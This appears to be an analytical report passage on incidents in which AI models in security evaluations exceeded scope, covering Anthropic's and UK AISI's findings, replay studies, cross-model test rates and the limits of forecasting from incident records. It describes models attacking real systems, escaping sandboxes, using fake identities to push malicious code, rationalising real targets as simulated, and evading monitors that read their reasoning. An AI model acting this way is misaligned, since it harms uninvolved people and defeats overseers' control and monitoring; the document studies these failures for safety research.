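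Anthropic writes that pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company is now adding such exercises, along with tests that run for thousands of steps.

Experience with Mythos Preview had already suggested that a brief audit could miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use the model widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should keep testing before release but rely more on staged release and live monitoring. The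 comparison is a little unfair to audits in general, because a day is very little time to examine an agent that may work for many hours on a single task.

Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that employees liked better, despite its slightly worse alignment results. As with GPT-4o, the preferences of people who had tried the model outweighed a weak warning.

The strongest warning was probably in Anthropic's own test transcripts. The break-ins happened in tests that the company regularly runs before release, and the one by Opus 4.6 dated from January 2026. Anthropic found three of the cases only in July, when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts, and the fourth in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, after Mythos 5's release in June. If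 Mythos 5's test took place before that release, it had already shown the failure directly. However, the tests measured hacking ability, so they could predict misconduct only if someone also checked the transcripts for it.

### The UK institute's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. The safeguards were off here too, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One of these was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5.

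In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

Nine in 43 is about 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The rate is therefore less certain than the interval suggests, even for this exercise.

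The institute had access to the public documents about Mythos 5. On July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, OpenAI had also disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

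In effect, the institute forecast that the new model would behave like its predecessors. Such forecasts were hard to improve on for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but they are less reliable when a new model can carry out plans the old one could not.

### Why a short test could have looked fine

Anthropic and the institute later replayed parts of the incidents by stopping a transcript at a chosen point, editing it and letting the model continue. Another model simulated the results of the first model's commands.

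In the original run at Anthropic, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic then showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Mythos 5 would have done fairly well on a test of recognising real systems, but it rarely used that ability in the middle of a long task.

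Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when it had taken one step since the reminder, and in 40% after three steps. A short test would mostly measure behavior right after an instruction, but the real runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

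In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the UK incident by adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task. Each piece indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

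A forecast based only on interviews would have been wrong for Mythos 5 and, to a lesser degree, for five of the six other models in the main comparison. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. Blandfort and Pawar had also found that models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behavior poorly.

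Mythos 5's explanations were biased toward conclusions that would let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every invalid argument they saw supported such a conclusion. The most common was that a file of notes for an AI coding assistant was evidence of a staged target, although many human programmers keep such files.

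Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason, which a test designed around Mythos 5 might not reveal. It already accepted that its target was a real company, and when Anthropic added further evidence of this, the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's systems fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice refusing access lowered the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 would therefore have looked safe in a test that included such a note, but that result would not apply to a customer who left it out.

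### Rates in the replications

Both organisations also built new simulated tests from the incidents, which allow comparisons between models. Anthropic's main test is a security exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counts the runs in which the model commits a severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, deceiving someone or breaking into an outsider's system. A second Anthropic test gives the model software or data work that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In its test of 100 security scenarios, the institute counts attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

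| Model | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (UK institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
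| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |

Across the eight models, the rank correlation between Anthropic's two tests is exactly zero, even though Anthropic designed both in response to the same summer's incidents and both test whether a model oversteps its limits to finish a task. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to leave its sandbox, although its chart ranks Sonnet 4.6 higher.) A third test, based on the breakout that OpenAI had disclosed, did not distinguish between the eight models because none of them carried out the attack.

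The results of Anthropic's security exercise and the institute's match much more closely on the ranking of the four models they share than on rates. The rate for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundred times as high in Anthropic's test as in the institute's, partly because Anthropic counts a wider range of acts. Anthropic also warns that its automated auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour.

The institute's 60% rate for Mythos 5 in simulation is at least 2.9 times the real rate in July, when at most nine of the 43 runs included an attempt to deliver malicious code. The simulation was not meant as a forecast, and it was harsher than the original exercise because every scenario began with a summary of failed attempts. A developer who had used it as a forecast would have correctly expected such attempts but overestimated how often they would occur.

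These tests may also exaggerate how much worse Mythos 5 is than other models, because their designers started from situations in which Mythos 5 had failed badly. Other models may have weaknesses in situations nobody has yet encountered, and tests built from these incidents would not include those situations.

Models can also score zero for different reasons. In the institute's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mainly harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's were mainly practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might overcome those obstacles, and the rates for GPT-5.5's successors were higher, at 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

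### Better conduct or better recognition

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in both organisations' tests, but it is unclear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested.

The case for better training rests mainly on Anthropic's retraining experiment, in which a copy of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises in respecting limits reasoned with less bias. But Anthropic measured the improvement in simulated audits, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the exercises also taught the model to recognise audits.

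The newer Claude models may have had lower attack rates because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in only 2% of runs did Mythos 5's reasoning consider whether it was in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did this much more often. The researchers therefore could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

If recognition explained the whole fall, Mythos 5.1 would never attack when it recognised a test and would otherwise attack as often as Mythos 5 did. It would then have to recognise 99.5% of the institute's runs as tests to lower the attack rate from 60% to 0.3%. In Anthropic's exercise, where the rate fell from 82% to 33%, it would have to recognise about 60%. The first figure is high but not implausible, given that GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every conventional test when asked. A mixture of the two explanations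 seems more likely than either alone.

Another kind of suspicion raises the rates, because a model that takes its environment to be simulated may conclude that an attack would hurt nobody. In Anthropic's exercise, every run with a severely harmful act included a statement that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. The statement was correct, which makes the behaviour hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the institute's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

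Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such misconduct as important evidence. Mythos 5 had given the same excuse when its targets were real. They also cite an OpenAI figure that models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal work traffic, so the mistake also occurs outside security tests.

### From unguarded tests to ordinary use

The Claude and UK incidents all happened during testing, not ordinary use. The testers had removed safeguards, set very difficult or impossible tasks and asked for an attack of some kind. The institute found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in normal work, where nobody has told the model to hack anything.

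The safeguards would probably have made a large difference. Anthropic ran its public cyber filters on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three almost immediately. A more general filter for the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models tend to do without safeguards than of how often they would harm the public. They are more relevant to the trusted partners who receive Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted.

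The underlying tendency also appears outside hacking. The sandbox test involved ordinary software and data work, and OpenAI's long-horizon model had worked around restrictions while doing normal tasks for employees. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the findings matter beyond testing because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision.

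How rare the behaviour seems depends almost entirely on which cases one counts. After the fourth break-in was discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work, and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. In the institute's exercise, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack a real system, and many came from other models. Neither figure predicts the rate a customer would see, because that depends on how often the customer's own work resembles the exercise.

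A search can also miss cases. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer that counted misbehaviour after release with a monitor that also read the reasoning could conclude that a reckless model was behaving well.

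### What a record of failures leaves out

A forecaster needs to know how often a warning leads to a failure. Studying only failures shows instead what share of failures followed a warning, which can be a very different number.

Incident reports can show how many harmful releases testers were uneasy about, but not how often their unease was mistaken, because nobody writes a report about a release that caused no harm. Suppose a company makes 200 releases, ten of which go badly wrong, and expert testers had felt uneasy about eight of the ten. The incident reports would show that the testers had felt uneasy about 80% of the releases that went wrong. If the testers had also felt uneasy about 57 of the 190 releases that went well, only eight of their 65 warnings, or 12%, would have been correct. If they had felt uneasy about just ten of those 190, the figure would be 44%, but the incident reports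 would be the same.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not say how often testers had worried about the other updates. Trusting the A/B test may have been reasonable given past experience, although the possible harm might have justified a delay even if most such worries had proved unfounded. Warnings that lead a company to cancel a release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, also can't be checked against how the model behaves in use.

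Hindsight makes the remaining signals look clearer than they were. System cards describe so many odd behaviours that readers can usually find a passage resembling an incident after it happens. Few readers would have predicted a break-in at a real company from a model's excuses for price-fixing. The passage would count as a forecast only if it had identified this behaviour as likely to become serious.

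Interpretations of incidents also change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Both organisations were reporting on their own mistakes, though they agreed to share material with METR for independent review.

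The record also contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. The institute discovered its case because its security team saw unusual data transfers, and a less conspicuous agent might have gone undetected.

Three cases can show that good test results sometimes precede a serious failure, but not how often that happens or which predictor is best. A fairer comparison would give reviewers the pre-release files of models that failed and of similar models that did not, without telling them which were which. Researchers could also record warnings in advance and follow up every model, whether or not it fails. One such warning is in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models in pre-release tests. The tests ran without Astra's cyber filters, so a fair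 check would compare the three models in real security work under the same safeguards, and would count the result even if Astra caused no trouble.
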